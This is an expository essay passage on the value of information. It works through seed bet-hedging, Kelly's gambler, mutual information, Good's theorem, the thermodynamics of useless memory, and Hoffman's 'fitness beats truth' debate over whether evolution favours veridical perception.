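In the example of the stones, eight extra bits of memory were useless to an agent whose goal never changed. In other cases extra knowledge helps a little, and we need a way to compare the benefit with the resources it uses. The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do with a piece of information than without it. For living things, the easiest case to calculate is a desert plant that lives for one season. Once its seed germinates, it has a single chance to reproduce, and in many years there isn't enough rain. Some of these plants' seeds wait a year or more to germinate, so no single drought kills them all. Biologists call this bet-hedging, and according to *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, they first proposed the idea to explain delayed germination in annual plants.

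Bergstrom and Lachmann use a simple model in *The fitness value of information*. Each year is one of two kinds, here wet or dry. Each seed develops for one kind of year and dies in the other, and all the seeds face the same weather. Suppose that wet and dry years are equally likely and unpredictable, and that each seed suited to the year's weather leaves four seeds.

If all the seeds develop for wet years, each leaves two on average, but the first dry year wipes out the line. If half develop for each kind of year, the line doubles every year. If 60% develop for wet years and 40% for dry ones, the average is still two, but the line grows by a factor of 2.4 in a wet year and 1.6 in a dry one. Over one wet year and one dry year, it grows 3.84-fold, while the evenly split line grows fourfold. Growth compounds, so over many generations selection favours the line with the highest average logarithm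 of yearly growth, even if another line has the same plain average.

### A gambler with a private wire

The mathematics comes from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), which imagines a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire while he can still bet on them. If the teams are evenly matched and the results he receives are always correct, he can bet everything at even odds and double his money each time.

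Now suppose the wire is right only 80% of the time. Betting everything still maximises the gambler's expected capital, which grows by a factor of 1.6 per bet, but sooner or later he will lose it all. Kelly proved that his money grows fastest in the long run if he bets 60% of it each time. A win then multiplies his capital by 1.6 and a loss by 0.4. After eight wins and two losses he has 6.87 times what he started with, an average factor of about 1.21 per bet.

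A plant with a weather cue that is right 80% of the time can do the same. When the cue indicates a wet year, 80% of its seeds should develop for wet weather and 20% for dry. The line then grows by a factor of 3.2 if the cue is right and 0.8 if it is wrong. Without a cue, the line would double each generation, so the cue multiplies its growth by 1.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong. Over many generations, these effects compound to a factor of 1.21 per generation.

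Kelly found that this gain equals the amount of information in the cue, as Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures it. The theory starts with *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If $p(e)$ is the probability of weather $e$, the entropy of the weather is:

$$H(E) = -\sum_e p(e)\log_2 p(e)$$

With two equally likely kinds of year, this is 1 bit. Once the plant has sensed the cue, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the remaining entropy, $H(E\mid C)$, is 0.722 bits. The *mutual information* between cue and weather is the reduction in uncertainty:

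$$I(E;C) = H(E) - H(E\mid C) = 1 - 0.722 = 0.278 \text{ bits}$$

One bit of growth is a doubling, so 0.278 bits is a factor of 2<sup>0.278</sup>, or 1.21. A cue that is right half the time carries no information. A cue that is *wrong* 80% of the time carries as much as one that is right 80% of the time, because a plant could evolve to respond to it in the opposite way.

To see why growth and information match, let $x(e)$ be the share of seeds that develop for weather $e$, and let $d_e$ be the number of offspring each of them leaves if that weather comes. The line's long-run growth, in bits per generation, is:

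$$g = \sum_e p(e)\log_2\big(d_e\,x(e)\big) = \sum_e p(e)\log_2 d_e \;-\; H(E) \;-\; D(p\,\|\,x)$$

The first sum on the right is the growth of a line that always knows the weather in advance. $D(p\,\|\,x)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of mismatch that de Blanc used for translating goals. It is zero when the shares of seeds equal the probabilities of the weather. Those shares are the best the plant can choose, and uncertainty then reduces its growth by $H(E)$. With a cue, the plant can match its seeds to the updated probabilities, and uncertainty reduces growth by only $H(E\mid C)$. The cue therefore adds $H(E) - H(E\mid C)$ to growth, which is the mutual information between the cue and the weather. The offspring numbers cancel, so the cue adds the same amount of growth whether a matching seed leaves four seeds or four hundred.

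### When a wrong guess isn't fatal

Most mistakes don't kill every seed. Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in *The fitness value of information*, a later paper with the same title, give an example in which each kind of seed leaves some offspring in either kind of year:

| | Seed for wet years | Seed for dry years |
|---|---|---|
| Wet year | 5 | 1 |
| Dry year | 1 | 3 |

If wet and dry years are equally likely, a plant with no cue should make 62.5% of its seeds the wet kind. A perfect cue still carries 1 bit of information, but it now adds only 0.65 bits of growth, because a plant without a cue loses less growth than before. A cue that is right 80% of the time adds 0.264 bits instead of 0.278.

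In this model a cue can never add more than its mutual information with the environment. Bergstrom and Lachmann argue this for a perfect cue by comparing a plant that senses the cue with one that imitates it without sensing the cue. Half the imitator's seeds do what the first plant's seeds do in a wet year, and half do what they do in a dry year. Whatever the weather, at least half the imitator's seeds behave like the first plant's, so it grows at least half as fast. A perfect cue about two equally likely kinds of year can therefore at most double growth, whatever the offspring numbers are.

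To analyze imperfect cues, Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues replace the real seeds with imaginary specialists, each of which survives only one kind of weather. In the table above, a seed for wet years does as well as a mixture of 5/7 wet specialists leaving 7 offspring each and 2/7 dry specialists leaving 3.5 each. If a plant could make these specialists, a cue's value would equal its information. But a plant with real seeds can't commit more than 5/7 of its effort to wet weather, even when the cue makes a wet year almost certain. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues prove that such limits reduce growth at least as much with a cue as without one, so a cue can be worth less than its information but not more.

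A cue's value can fall to zero. Suppose that 90% of years are wet and that a faint cue raises the chance of a wet year to 95% or lowers it to 85%. The cue carries about 0.02 bits of information about the weather. But with the offspring numbers in the table, the plant should make only seeds for wet years whenever the chance of a wet year is above 5/7, or about 71%. The cue never changes what the plant should do, so it adds nothing to growth, even though it is accurate and concerns something that matters.

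The limit also depends on all the seeds sharing the same weather. Bergstrom and Lachmann contrast drought with predators, which mostly attack members of a herd separately. Suppose each seed lands in its own wet or dry patch, independently of the others, and has its own 80% cue. With enough seeds, the lucky ones make up for the unlucky ones every year, so the lineage grows at the average number of offspring per seed. If a match yields four offspring and a mismatch none, every seed should follow its cue. This raises the average from 2 to 3.2, a factor of 1.6, well above the limit of 1.21 when the seeds share the same weather. Kelly noticed the same exception for a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should bet the whole dollar on the team more likely to win.

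The theory is harder to test on real plants. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues report that in the best studies, the variation in germination and similar traits agrees quantitatively with the predicted optimum. But biologists often can't tell whether seeds vary at random or in response to cues, so the field evidence supports bet-hedging better than it supports any particular value for a cue.

### Knowledge that has nothing to do with rain

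Shannon's measure does not distinguish useful from useless information. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues point out that knowing when the sun rises on Mars is as much information as knowing when it rises on Earth, although hardly any species on Earth could use the Martian times. *Information and fitness* (2007) likewise criticizes Shannon's theory for having no place for the value or meaning of information. In the seed model, only information about the weather can affect growth. Martian sunrises have nothing to do with desert rain, so a cue about them adds zero bits of information about the weather and cannot affect growth.

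Suppose that sensing such a cue leaves a plant with 2% fewer offspring per generation than a rival that lacks the sense but is otherwise identical. If the two lines start at equal size, then after 100 generations the sensing plant's line will be 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 13%, of the size of its rival's, even though it knows more.

The same 2% loss can be well worth it for a weather cue. Bergstrom and Lachmann define the fitness value of information as the greatest loss of fitness that selection would favour in exchange for it. If mismatched seeds die, selection would favour using a cue that is right 80% of the time even if sensing it reduced the plant's offspring by up to 17.5%. A 2% loss reduces growth by about 0.029 bits, and a weather cue has to be right about 60% of the time to make up for that.

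### Knowledge that may become useful later

Knowledge can also have *option value*, which comes from being able to use it later if needed. Suppose that a plant can sense autumn clouds and winter temperature. In most generations, the clouds predict rain with 80% accuracy and the temperature predicts nothing. In a share *q* of generations, the reverse is true. Suppose also that the seeds can somehow tell which cue is working, and that sensing temperature reduces the plant's offspring by 2% in every generation.

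The temperature cue adds 0.278 bits of growth in a share *q* of generations and subtracts 0.029 bits in all of them. It therefore increases growth on average when 0.278*q* is greater than 0.029, or when *q* is above about 0.105. A sense that is useful in only one generation out of ten slightly reduces average growth, but one that is useful in two out of ten increases it. An observer who studied the plant for only a few generations might wrongly conclude that it was wasting its resources.

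The threshold is higher under less favourable assumptions. If the clouds always work as a cue and the two cues make independent errors, the temperature adds only 0.182 bits when it works, so it has to work in about 16% of generations. Seeds also benefit less from a cue if they can't detect whether it is working. A plant with no other cue would have to rely on the temperature equally every year, and the temperature would have to work in about a third of generations to be right 60% of the time overall.

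Knowledge that could save a line from a rare disaster has limited value when the line can hedge. Imagine a drought that comes once in a thousand generations and kills every seed that hasn't developed for it. A line of plants that always makes one drought-proof seed in a thousand will survive without any warning, though with a much smaller population. The entropy of such a rare event is only 0.0114 bits, so even a perfect warning is worth giving up no more than about 0.8% of offspring per generation. If the warning reduced offspring by 2%, it would be worthwhile only if the drought came more often than about once in 340 generations. This reasoning assumes that the population is large and can produce some drought-proof seeds at random. In a small population, one seed in a thousand might mean no survivors, and a warning could then be worth much more.

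### Good's theorem

A useless cue reduced the plant's growth only because sensing it carried a penalty. Without that penalty, the plant could have ignored the cue and done no worse. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved more generally that free information never lowers a rational decision-maker's expected utility. The philosopher Skyrms restates the proof in *The Value of Knowledge* and reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in a manuscript in the 1920s.

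Suppose that you can choose now among acts $A_1, A_2, \ldots$, or first make a free observation with possible results $e_1, e_2, \ldots$ and then choose. Let $EU(A_j\mid e_k)$ be the expected utility of act $A_j$ after result $e_k$. The theorem is:

$$\sum_k \Pr(e_k)\,\max_j EU(A_j\mid e_k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k \Pr(e_k)\,EU(A_j\mid e_k)$$

On the left, you pick the best act after seeing the result, while on the right you have to pick the same act for every result. The left side can't be smaller, because you could always ignore the result and do what you would have done without it. The two sides are equal if the same act is best whatever the result.

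The first person in the earlier umbrella example, who thought rain and dry weather equally likely, took the umbrella and expected a utility of 4. Whether a free forecast would help her depends on how accurate it is.

| Accuracy of the forecast | What she does | Expected utility | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | always takes the umbrella | 4.0 | 0 |
| 80% | follows the forecast | 4.6 | 0.6 |
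| 100% | follows the forecast | 5.5 | 1.5 |

The 60% forecast is better than a coin toss, but even when it predicts dry weather, rain is still likely enough that she should take the umbrella.

Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions. Making the observation must not use up money, time or anything else the agent values, and it must not change the things observed or the acts available. Striking a dry match to test it, for example, leaves it unusable. The agent must also be certain that she will update her beliefs by the rules of probability and then choose the best act. People who know that bad news makes them panic can't be certain of this.

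*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* argues that the proof relies on further, unstated conditions. A reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography may prefer not to learn who the murderer is, because knowing would spoil the novel. One could answer that reading a novel with a known ending is a different act, so the example breaks the rule that the acts stay the same. A less familiar example is harder to dismiss. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence favouring either, and has put a dollar in that one. You can therefore expect to get the dollar if you just choose. Someone then offers you a note that names the box with the dollar, and you think the note is 90% reliable. If you read it, you will follow it, and your expected winnings will drop to 90 cents. The note lowers your expected winnings because the psychologist placed the dollar on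 the assumption that you wouldn't have this information.

The theorem also depends on the theory of rational choice. Evidential decision theory ranks an act by how good the news would be if you learned you had done it. Suppose a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expects you to take that box alone, leaving a second box in which you can see a thousand dollars. Skyrms imagines that you may look inside the closed box before choosing. If you followed evidential theory, you would refuse, because you know that after looking you would take both boxes whatever you saw, and taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show that the theorem also fails under some plausible rules for choosing when an agent's beliefs are imprecise, such as when someone can say only that the chance of rain is between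 30% and 60%.

Most of these exceptions require clever predictors or unusual beliefs, and an animal deciding where to look for food will seldom meet them. In ordinary cases, the important condition is that the agent gives up nothing to get the information. Biologists have a similar result, that the reproductive value of information is never negative. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (Field and Bonsall, 2017) challenges an assumption that result makes about collecting information. Under Good's theorem, an agent has no reason to give up even a little for information that could not change any of its choices, so we need another explanation when people and animals do so.

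### The energy cost of useless memory

The 2% loss in the seed example was an assumption, but physics does set a minimum amount of energy that a system must use for some useless memory. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) considers any system whose state responds to a changing signal, such as a molecule that changes shape with the chemistry around it. The system's state is a kind of memory of the signal. If the signal has any regularity, the state also carries some information about the signal's next value.

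Let $I_{\text{mem}}$ be the mutual information between the system's state and the present signal, and let $I_{\text{pred}}$ be the mutual information between that same state and the next signal. Still and colleagues call the difference "useless nostalgia", and prove that:

$$\frac{\langle W_{\text{diss}}\rangle}{k_B T} = I_{\text{mem}} - I_{\text{pred}}$$

$\langle W_{\text{diss}}\rangle$ is the average energy wasted when the signal changes. $T$ is the temperature, and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Information is in natural units (nats), and one bit is about 0.69 nats. The formula holds because a state that closely matches the signal stores a small amount of usable energy. When the signal changes, the match weakens, and the energy that depended on the lost part of the match can no longer do work.

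For example, suppose that a molecular sensor records exactly whether today is wet or dry, and that tomorrow's weather is the same as today's 80% of the time. The sensor stores 1 bit, but only 0.278 bits of that help predict tomorrow's weather. The other 0.722 bits are nostalgia. At room temperature, each bit of nostalgia wastes about 0.017 electronvolts of energy, so the sensor wastes about 0.0125 electronvolts a day. A molecule of ATP, the fuel that cells use, releases about 0.5 electronvolts, enough to cover that waste for 40 days. The sensor would waste nothing if the weather never changed.

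The proof assumes that the system stays in contact with surroundings at a constant temperature, that its next state depends only on its current state and the signal, and that it does not affect the signal. Animals break the last condition whenever they move, because moving changes what they sense. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) allows for this by defining an agent as fully predictive when its memory holds all the information from its past actions and observations that helps predict the next observation.

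The theorem has little to do with knowledge that is useless for survival, such as a plant's knowledge of Martian sunrises. A sensor that tracked those sunrises perfectly would also predict them perfectly, so it would have no nostalgia and would not have to waste any energy, although no plant could benefit from it. A fact unrelated to the present signal adds nothing to $I_{\text{mem}}$, however long the system stores it. *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* (2019) proves a similar limit for machines that generate patterns, where the waste comes from information that the machine remembers about the past, never uses in the future and then *discards*. The thermodynamic penalty therefore applies to memory that fails to predict, which makes it different from natural selection, where even memory that predicts very well is penalised if it doesn't help the organism.

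The minimum is also tiny compared with the energy brains use. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. At 17 thousandths of an electronvolt per bit, that is enough for about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits of nostalgia every second, or tens of billions for each neuron, though a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second. The minimum may matter more for single molecules. Still and colleagues mention molecular machines that approach 100% efficiency under natural conditions, and suggest that saving energy this way gives organisms a competitive advantage. But a few useless bits in a brain would waste far too little energy to affect natural selection. If useless knowledge is a burden for an animal, the burden must come mostly from growing and running the tissue that acquires and stores it, and biologists have tried to measure this in flies and fish.

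## Simulated creatures: does evolution favour seeing the truth?

An animal's senses can make only a limited number of distinctions, so detecting one difference may prevent it from detecting another. Natural selection would therefore affect which differences the animal detects even if information used no energy. Vision scientists have usually assumed that selection favours accurate senses, because an animal that mistook a tiger for a rabbit would soon die. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman disagrees. According to his *interface theory of perception*, our senses evolved to guide useful behaviour by hiding the real world. He compares perception to a computer desktop, where a blue rectangular icon helps us open a file that is neither blue nor rectangular.

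### Choosing between territories

Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, used simulated creatures to test the usual assumption that evolution favours veridical perceptions, meaning ones that are true to the world. They distinguished three kinds of perceiver. A naive realist sees the world completely and exactly. A critical realist sees less, but the relations between its percepts (what it registers when it senses something) match relations in the world, so if one tree looks taller than another, it is. An interface creature's percepts need not match the world in either way.

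In the simplest game, two creatures from a very large population meet and choose between three territories, each with 1 to 100 units of food. A "truth" creature sees the exact amounts. A "simple" creature sees green if a territory has more than some threshold amount and red otherwise, and it picks a green territory at random if there is one. Seeing more takes time and energy, so the simple creature chooses first when the two kinds meet, and Mark and colleagues subtract the energy from the truth creature's food. Creatures that get more food leave more offspring.

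We can calculate from their formulas that the simple creature loses little by its ignorance. With the best threshold, about 58, it averages 69.7 units when it chooses first, and perfect knowledge would raise that to 75.5. Choosing second is therefore enough to drive the truth creatures to extinction, even without the energy penalty. A truth creature gets about 55 units against a simple one, while two simple creatures that meet get about 59 each.

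In this game, green always means more food than red, so the simple creature is a critical realist. The game therefore shows only that part of the truth can be more useful than all of it when knowledge takes time to acquire, not that false perception wins. Interface creatures gain their advantage when more of a resource isn't always better. Mark and colleagues found that these creatures could then drive both kinds of realist to extinction.

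*Exploring the interface theory of perception*, by Hoffman's co-authors Singh and Prakash, describes later simulations in which both perceptions and actions evolved. The first creatures were very bad at finding food. After hundreds of generations, their descendants were experts at it, but none of them perceived the world as it really is.

### Water for nesting and drinking

A small example shows why an interface can win, and what happens when a creature has more than one goal. Suppose the amount of water at a site is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A nest can dry out or flood, so the payoff for nesting is 1 when the amount is 50 and falls in a straight line to 0 at either end. A creature senses two sites and nests at the one it prefers, choosing at random if they look the same.

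If the creature's percepts are "low" and "high", with the border at 50, both kinds of site have an average payoff of 0.5, so its senses give it no reason to prefer either site and its own average payoff is 0.5. If its percepts are instead "middling", for amounts from 25 to 75, and "extreme", for all other amounts, middling sites have an average payoff of 0.75 and extreme ones 0.25. At least one of the two sites is middling three quarters of the time, so the creature's average payoff is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.625. It does better with these percepts, although it can't distinguish a nearly dry site from a nearly flooded one.

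The creature also has to drink, and its payoff from drinking rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the amount of water increases. The table shows the payoffs for various creatures that use the same percepts for both goals but can prefer different percepts for each.

| What the creature can distinguish | Nesting | Drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Low and high | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Middling and extreme | 0.625 | 0.5 |
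| Four quarters of the range of water | 0.625 | 0.656 |
| Four levels of nesting payoff | 0.656 | 0.5 |
| The exact amount | 0.667 | 0.667 |

With four percepts, one for each quarter of the range, the creature does as well at nesting as the "middling and extreme" creature and much better at drinking. Its percepts also keep the true order of the amounts. But if nesting were its only goal, it would do better to use its four percepts for four levels of nesting payoff. Sensing the quarters is better once more than one choice in six is about drinking.

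If the two goals are equally common, a creature with either pair of percepts scores an average of 0.563, and one that senses the quarters scores 0.641. Knowing the exact amount would add only 0.026 to that, so a small penalty for extra precision would cancel the benefit.

John Hummel, one of Hoffman's critics, argued that the borders between the realist's percepts in Hoffman's example were badly placed. If one percept had covered the amounts just above and below the best one, he said, the realist would have done as well as its rival. Singh and Prakash answered that percepts of equal width give the best estimate of the true amount, so moving the borders makes the realist less accurate.

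The water example supports part of each claim. A creature with three equal bands earns 0.611 from nesting. Widening the middle band to run from 25 to 75 raises this to 0.625, but also raises the creature's typical error in estimating the amount of water from 9.6 to 11.4 units. Its percepts still keep the right order, so it remains a critical realist. A creature that saw three levels of nesting payoff instead would earn 0.648, so moving the borders removes only part of the interface's advantage.

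### The "Fitness Beats Truth" theorem

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, drafted in 2017 and published online in 2020, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues tried to prove that results like these hold in general. Their theorem compares two ways of choosing, used by two creatures with the same senses. Both creatures know how common each state of the world is, how likely each state is to produce each percept, and what each state is worth to them.

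The "truth" creature works out which state most probably caused each percept and acts as if that state were certain. The "fitness-only" creature works out the average payoff for each percept across all the possible states, giving more weight to the more probable ones, and takes the option with the highest average.

Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods and two percepts, here called red and green.

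| Food | Share of all food | Chance of looking red | Chance of looking green | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Red food is most likely to be B, and green food is most likely to be C. When offered one of each, the truth creature believes it is choosing between B and C, so it takes the red one. The fitness-only creature takes the green one, because green food is worth 6.6 on average and red food only 5. Green food has the higher average because it has a one in five chance of being the very nutritious A.

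The theorem concerns how often this advantage appears. If $|X|$ is the number of percepts, then over all possible payoffs and prior probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{fitness-only dominates truth}) \ge \frac{|X|-3}{|X|-1}$$

A strategy dominates its rival if it does at least as well as the rival against both kinds of opponent and better against at least one. In a large population, the dominant strategy takes over. The bound is 50% with 5 percepts, 90% with 21 and 99% with 201.

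The fitness-only creature always prefers the percept with the highest average payoff, so the truth creature can never prefer a better one. The fitness-only creature can therefore fail to dominate only if both prefer the same percept. Prakash and colleagues count the ways this could happen and find that its probability is at most 2/(|*X*| − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the lower bound on the probability that the fitness-only creature dominates.

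The count treats the two creatures' preferences as largely unrelated. That is reasonable if payoffs vary randomly from one amount to the next, as the theorem allows, but many real payoffs change gradually. Suppose the water creature senses only which quarter of the range an amount falls in, and amounts in the middle of each quarter are slightly more common than the rest. A truth creature will then assume amounts of 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5. For nesting, these are worth 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, which equal or very nearly equal the average payoffs for the four quarters, so it will make the same choices as a fitness-only creature.

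A more basic problem is that the losing creature has the same information as the winner but ignores part of it, so it doesn't lose because it knows too much. In the umbrella example, a person who thought there was a 40% chance of rain should still have taken her umbrella, because taking it was worth 3.6 to her and leaving it at home was worth 3. If she had left it behind because the day would probably be dry, she would have been ignoring the 40% chance of rain, which we wouldn't usually describe as being too concerned with the truth.

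The fitness-only creature also needs accurate probabilities. A scientist with an excellent model of the world who also allowed for her remaining doubts would count as one. Worden (2024) makes a similar point against the theorem in *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition*. He argues that the fittest possible animal chooses its actions as if using a formula that resembles Bayes' rule, the standard way to update beliefs on evidence, and concludes that fitness needs truth.

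The theorem is therefore good evidence against acting on one best guess. It provides little evidence about which senses will evolve, because both creatures have the same ones. *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) calls the basic result circular, since evolution favours whatever improves fitness, and criticises it for not identifying which features of the world do so.

Hoffman's group addressed the senses more directly in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, a 2020 paper on how often payoffs have the same structure as the world. They hardly ever do if every assignment of payoffs is equally likely. For example, if 11 amounts of water have 11 different payoffs in random order, the chance that the payoffs steadily rise or steadily fall with the amount is about one in 20 million. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* concludes that arguing from natural selection to accurate perception requires strong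 new assumptions about payoffs. But payoffs in nature are not in random order. A site with 51 units of water is usually about as good as one with 50, and if payoffs really were random, an animal would gain little by sensing water at all.

### Berke and colleagues' simulations

Hoffman and Singh (2012) pointed out that payoffs depend on the animal, its condition and what it is doing, as well as on the world. They left open whether senses that served many goals would become more accurate, but saw no principled reason to expect it. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues tested this in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022) by adding goals to Hoffman's kind of simulation.

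Berke and colleagues simulated a world in which a resource comes in 11 possible amounts, and each creature sees every amount as either red or green. Its perception counts as veridical if all the amounts below some point are one colour and all those above it are the other. Only about 1% of the 2,048 possible colourings meet this condition. Each goal is a payoff function that gives the value of every amount. The researchers chose these functions at random but excluded any that only rose or only fell, because perception tuned to such a goal would be veridical anyway.

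Each simulation began with 1,000 randomly coloured creatures. In every generation they made 100 choices, each among 2 to 11 options and for a goal drawn at random from the available set. A creature always knew its current goal and chose the colour with the higher average payoff for that goal, but it couldn't change its colouring. Creatures that earned more had more offspring, and each of the 11 colours had a one in a thousand chance of switching when a parent reproduced. Berke and colleagues tested nine different numbers of goals, running 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each.

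| Number of available goals | Simulations in which the most common perception was veridical |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

The result for one goal is close to Hoffman's, and most of the 8% arose because the best amounts happened to lie near one end. With 2,000 goals, 82% of the final creatures divided the amounts almost evenly, five in one colour and six in the other. Another 11% differed from that split only in the colour of an amount at one end.

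Veridical perception can evolve without hundreds of goals. Many of the random goals were very similar, and fewer goals are enough if they differ more. Berke and colleagues also ran simulations with two goals, varying how much the payoff functions overlapped. When the two goals were nearly identical, about 10% of simulations ended with veridical perception. This rose to 91% when the functions overlapped by half and to 100% when they overlapped by about a tenth. Similarly, for the stones in an earlier section, five sufficiently different goals made every feature worth recording.

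The simulations depend on the assumption that perception stays the same when the goal changes. Otherwise a creature could use one interface for nesting and another for drinking. Berke and colleagues defend the assumption with visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with differently pointed ends look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. They also note that a well-known reported effect, that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, vanished when experimenters gave people another explanation for the backpack. They admit that this view of perception is controversial and make their conclusion conditional on it.

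Singh and Prakash had already proposed a compromise in which evolution probably produces several interfaces, but fewer than the animal has goals. An animal with a separate interface for every goal would need an enormous brain, while one with a single interface couldn't tune it closely to any goal. This weakens Berke and colleagues' conclusion only if the animal has enough interfaces for its goals. Berke and colleagues concede that senses with more dimensions than the animal has goals could devote a dimension to each goal. They suggest that a dung beetle might have only one goal for its ball of dung, and that the interface theory might be right about such animals.

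Their simulated creatures are far from seeing the world as it is. The simulation has only two colours and one resource, so "veridical" means only that the creatures can tell large amounts from small ones. Still, the result shows that payoff alone can favour percepts that preserve the order of things in the world, which Hoffman's group had said would happen only by accident.

### Learning and changing environments

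An animal can often improve its situation instead of just choosing between sites. Suppose the scale from 0 to 100 measures the water in the creature's body, and 50 is again best. Levels of 10 and 90 both have a payoff of 0.2, so an interface tuned to payoff would give them the same percept. The creature could tell that something was wrong but not whether to drink. Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* recounts an objection of this kind from 2015, which said that Hoffman considered adaptation only over many generations and ignored how animals correct imbalances during their own lives. To correct an imbalance, an animal needs to sense the amount separately from how good or bad it is.

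Hoffman could answer that drinking has its own payoff, high at level 10 and low at level 90, and that a good interface would respond to this difference. That seems right, but an interface tuned to the payoff of every useful action would show whether the level was too high or too low, and the objection was that a creature needs this information.

Payoffs can also change. Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2023), in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, imagine sparrows that eat small worms. The sparrows prefer larger worms, so a mutation that makes worms smaller spreads, and a sparrow now needs more of them for a full meal. A sparrow whose perception was tuned to the old payoffs would keep looking for the old number of worms, while one that could see their size would move to a place with more or bigger worms. Before the change, seeing size was slightly harmful because it used resources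 without improving the sparrow's meals. Angelucci and colleagues call such information apparently useless, and it has option value in the sense used for the desert plant.

Angelucci and colleagues also describe a model with two resources whose amounts rise and fall slightly out of step. Payoff depends on both amounts and on how far out of step they are. An interface species senses exactly what was valuable at the start, while a critical realist species uses the same number of bits to track both resources roughly. The interface species does better at first but falls behind as conditions change. They call the model a sketch, and it assumes that the interface stays fixed.

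Hummel had made a similar objection, that a realist would win if the best amount changed from 50 today to 75 tomorrow. Singh and Prakash replied that an interface may be able to adapt just as fast. Prakash and colleagues also say their theorem covers changing payoffs, because both creatures face the same payoffs at each moment. But their creatures know the current payoffs, so the theorem leaves out the time it takes to discover a change.

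If the best amount for nesting moves to 75, with the payoff still falling in a straight line to 0 at each end, the "middling and extreme" creature earns 0.583 instead of 0.625. It can't improve by learning, because its senses don't distinguish 30 from 70. The creature that senses quarters also earns 0.583 at first, but returns to 0.625 once it learns that the third quarter is now the best and the first the worst. An interface creature could match this with only two percepts if it moved its borders to 37.5 and 87.5. So the dispute is about how quickly perception itself can change. Extra distinctions are useful in a changing world if moving the borders takes many generations, as Angelucci and colleagues assume, but much less useful if an animal can move them in an afternoon. Neither group measured how quickly a real animal can do this.

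### What does the winning creature perceive?

Another critic, Scott Jordan, noted that the interface theory and the theories it attacks both hold that perception corresponds to something. In the water example, a creature that perceives levels of nesting payoff is always right about how good a site is. One could say that it perceives a truth about payoffs instead of a truth about water. Even "middling" truly describes any site with between 25 and 75 units.

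Singh and Prakash reply that they don't claim animals perceive payoffs accurately. An animal's percepts only have to be a little better tuned to payoffs than its competitors'. A simulation in *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) supports them, because its agents evolved to misperceive even the payoffs of a game. In the less competitive settings, this made them cooperate. An agent that suddenly saw the real payoffs could have gained in the short term by exploiting its neighbours. This is a good answer to the claim that winning creatures must represent payoffs truly, although the agents' delusions were useful only because their neighbours shared them.

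Another example of useful error is the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's imaginary prey animal, mentioned in a comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019). It sees a predator 30 feet away as if it were 20 feet away, and survives because it runs sooner. But if it shortened every distance by a third, it would still see which of two predators was nearer, so Mark and colleagues would classify it as a critical realist. "Accurate" can mean having the right value or the right order, and an argument against one kind of accuracy may not apply to the other.

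Hoffman and his co-authors claim much more than that some percepts are biased. Singh and Prakash say that space, time and physical objects are the wrong terms for describing reality. *Interfacing consciousness*, a later statement of the theory, puts the probability that a perceived apple is really there at almost zero. In *Objects of consciousness*, Hoffman and Prakash (2014) discuss the objection that truth is very useful when a tiger is charging at you. On their view, something in the world causes a person to see a predator, but it almost certainly doesn't resemble one.

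The games can't support such a strong conclusion by themselves. They assume a world with definite amounts of food or water and test which creatures do well in it. Hoffman's group can treat this as an assumption for the sake of argument. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), the journal version of the theorem, says it starts from the premise that perception involves inference about the objective world. Showing that such inference is a poor strategy would count against the usual theory of vision, but it wouldn't show that apples don't exist. An animal that can tell warm places from cold ones has detected a real difference, even though it knows nothing about moving particles.

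### Which distinctions selection keeps

Dalla Riva's preprint offers a mathematical account that includes both Hoffman's and Berke and colleagues' results. It assumes, as Berke and colleagues do, that an animal uses one fixed set of percepts for all its tasks. Each task $f$ gives every state of the world a value, and some tasks are more common or more important than others. The account measures how much it matters to distinguish two states, $w_1$ and $w_2$, by the average squared difference in their values:

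$$\sigma^2(w_1,w_2) = \mathbb{E}_f\big[(f(w_1)-f(w_2))^2\big]$$

For example, sites with 10 and 90 units of water are equally good for nesting, but for drinking they are worth 0.1 and 0.9. If the creature only nests, $\sigma^2$ is 0. If half its choices are about drinking, $\sigma^2$ is half of 0.8<sup>2</sup>, or 0.32.

Dalla Riva proves that an animal with enough percepts does best by giving different percepts to any two states for which $\sigma^2$ is above zero. It loses nothing by giving the same percept to states for which $\sigma^2$ is zero. He calls this "ecologically veridical" perception. With one task, it can be an interface like "middling and extreme". A new kind of task can add to the distinctions the animal needs but can never remove any. The world-model theorems in an earlier section lead to a similar conclusion about agents that have to pursue many goals.

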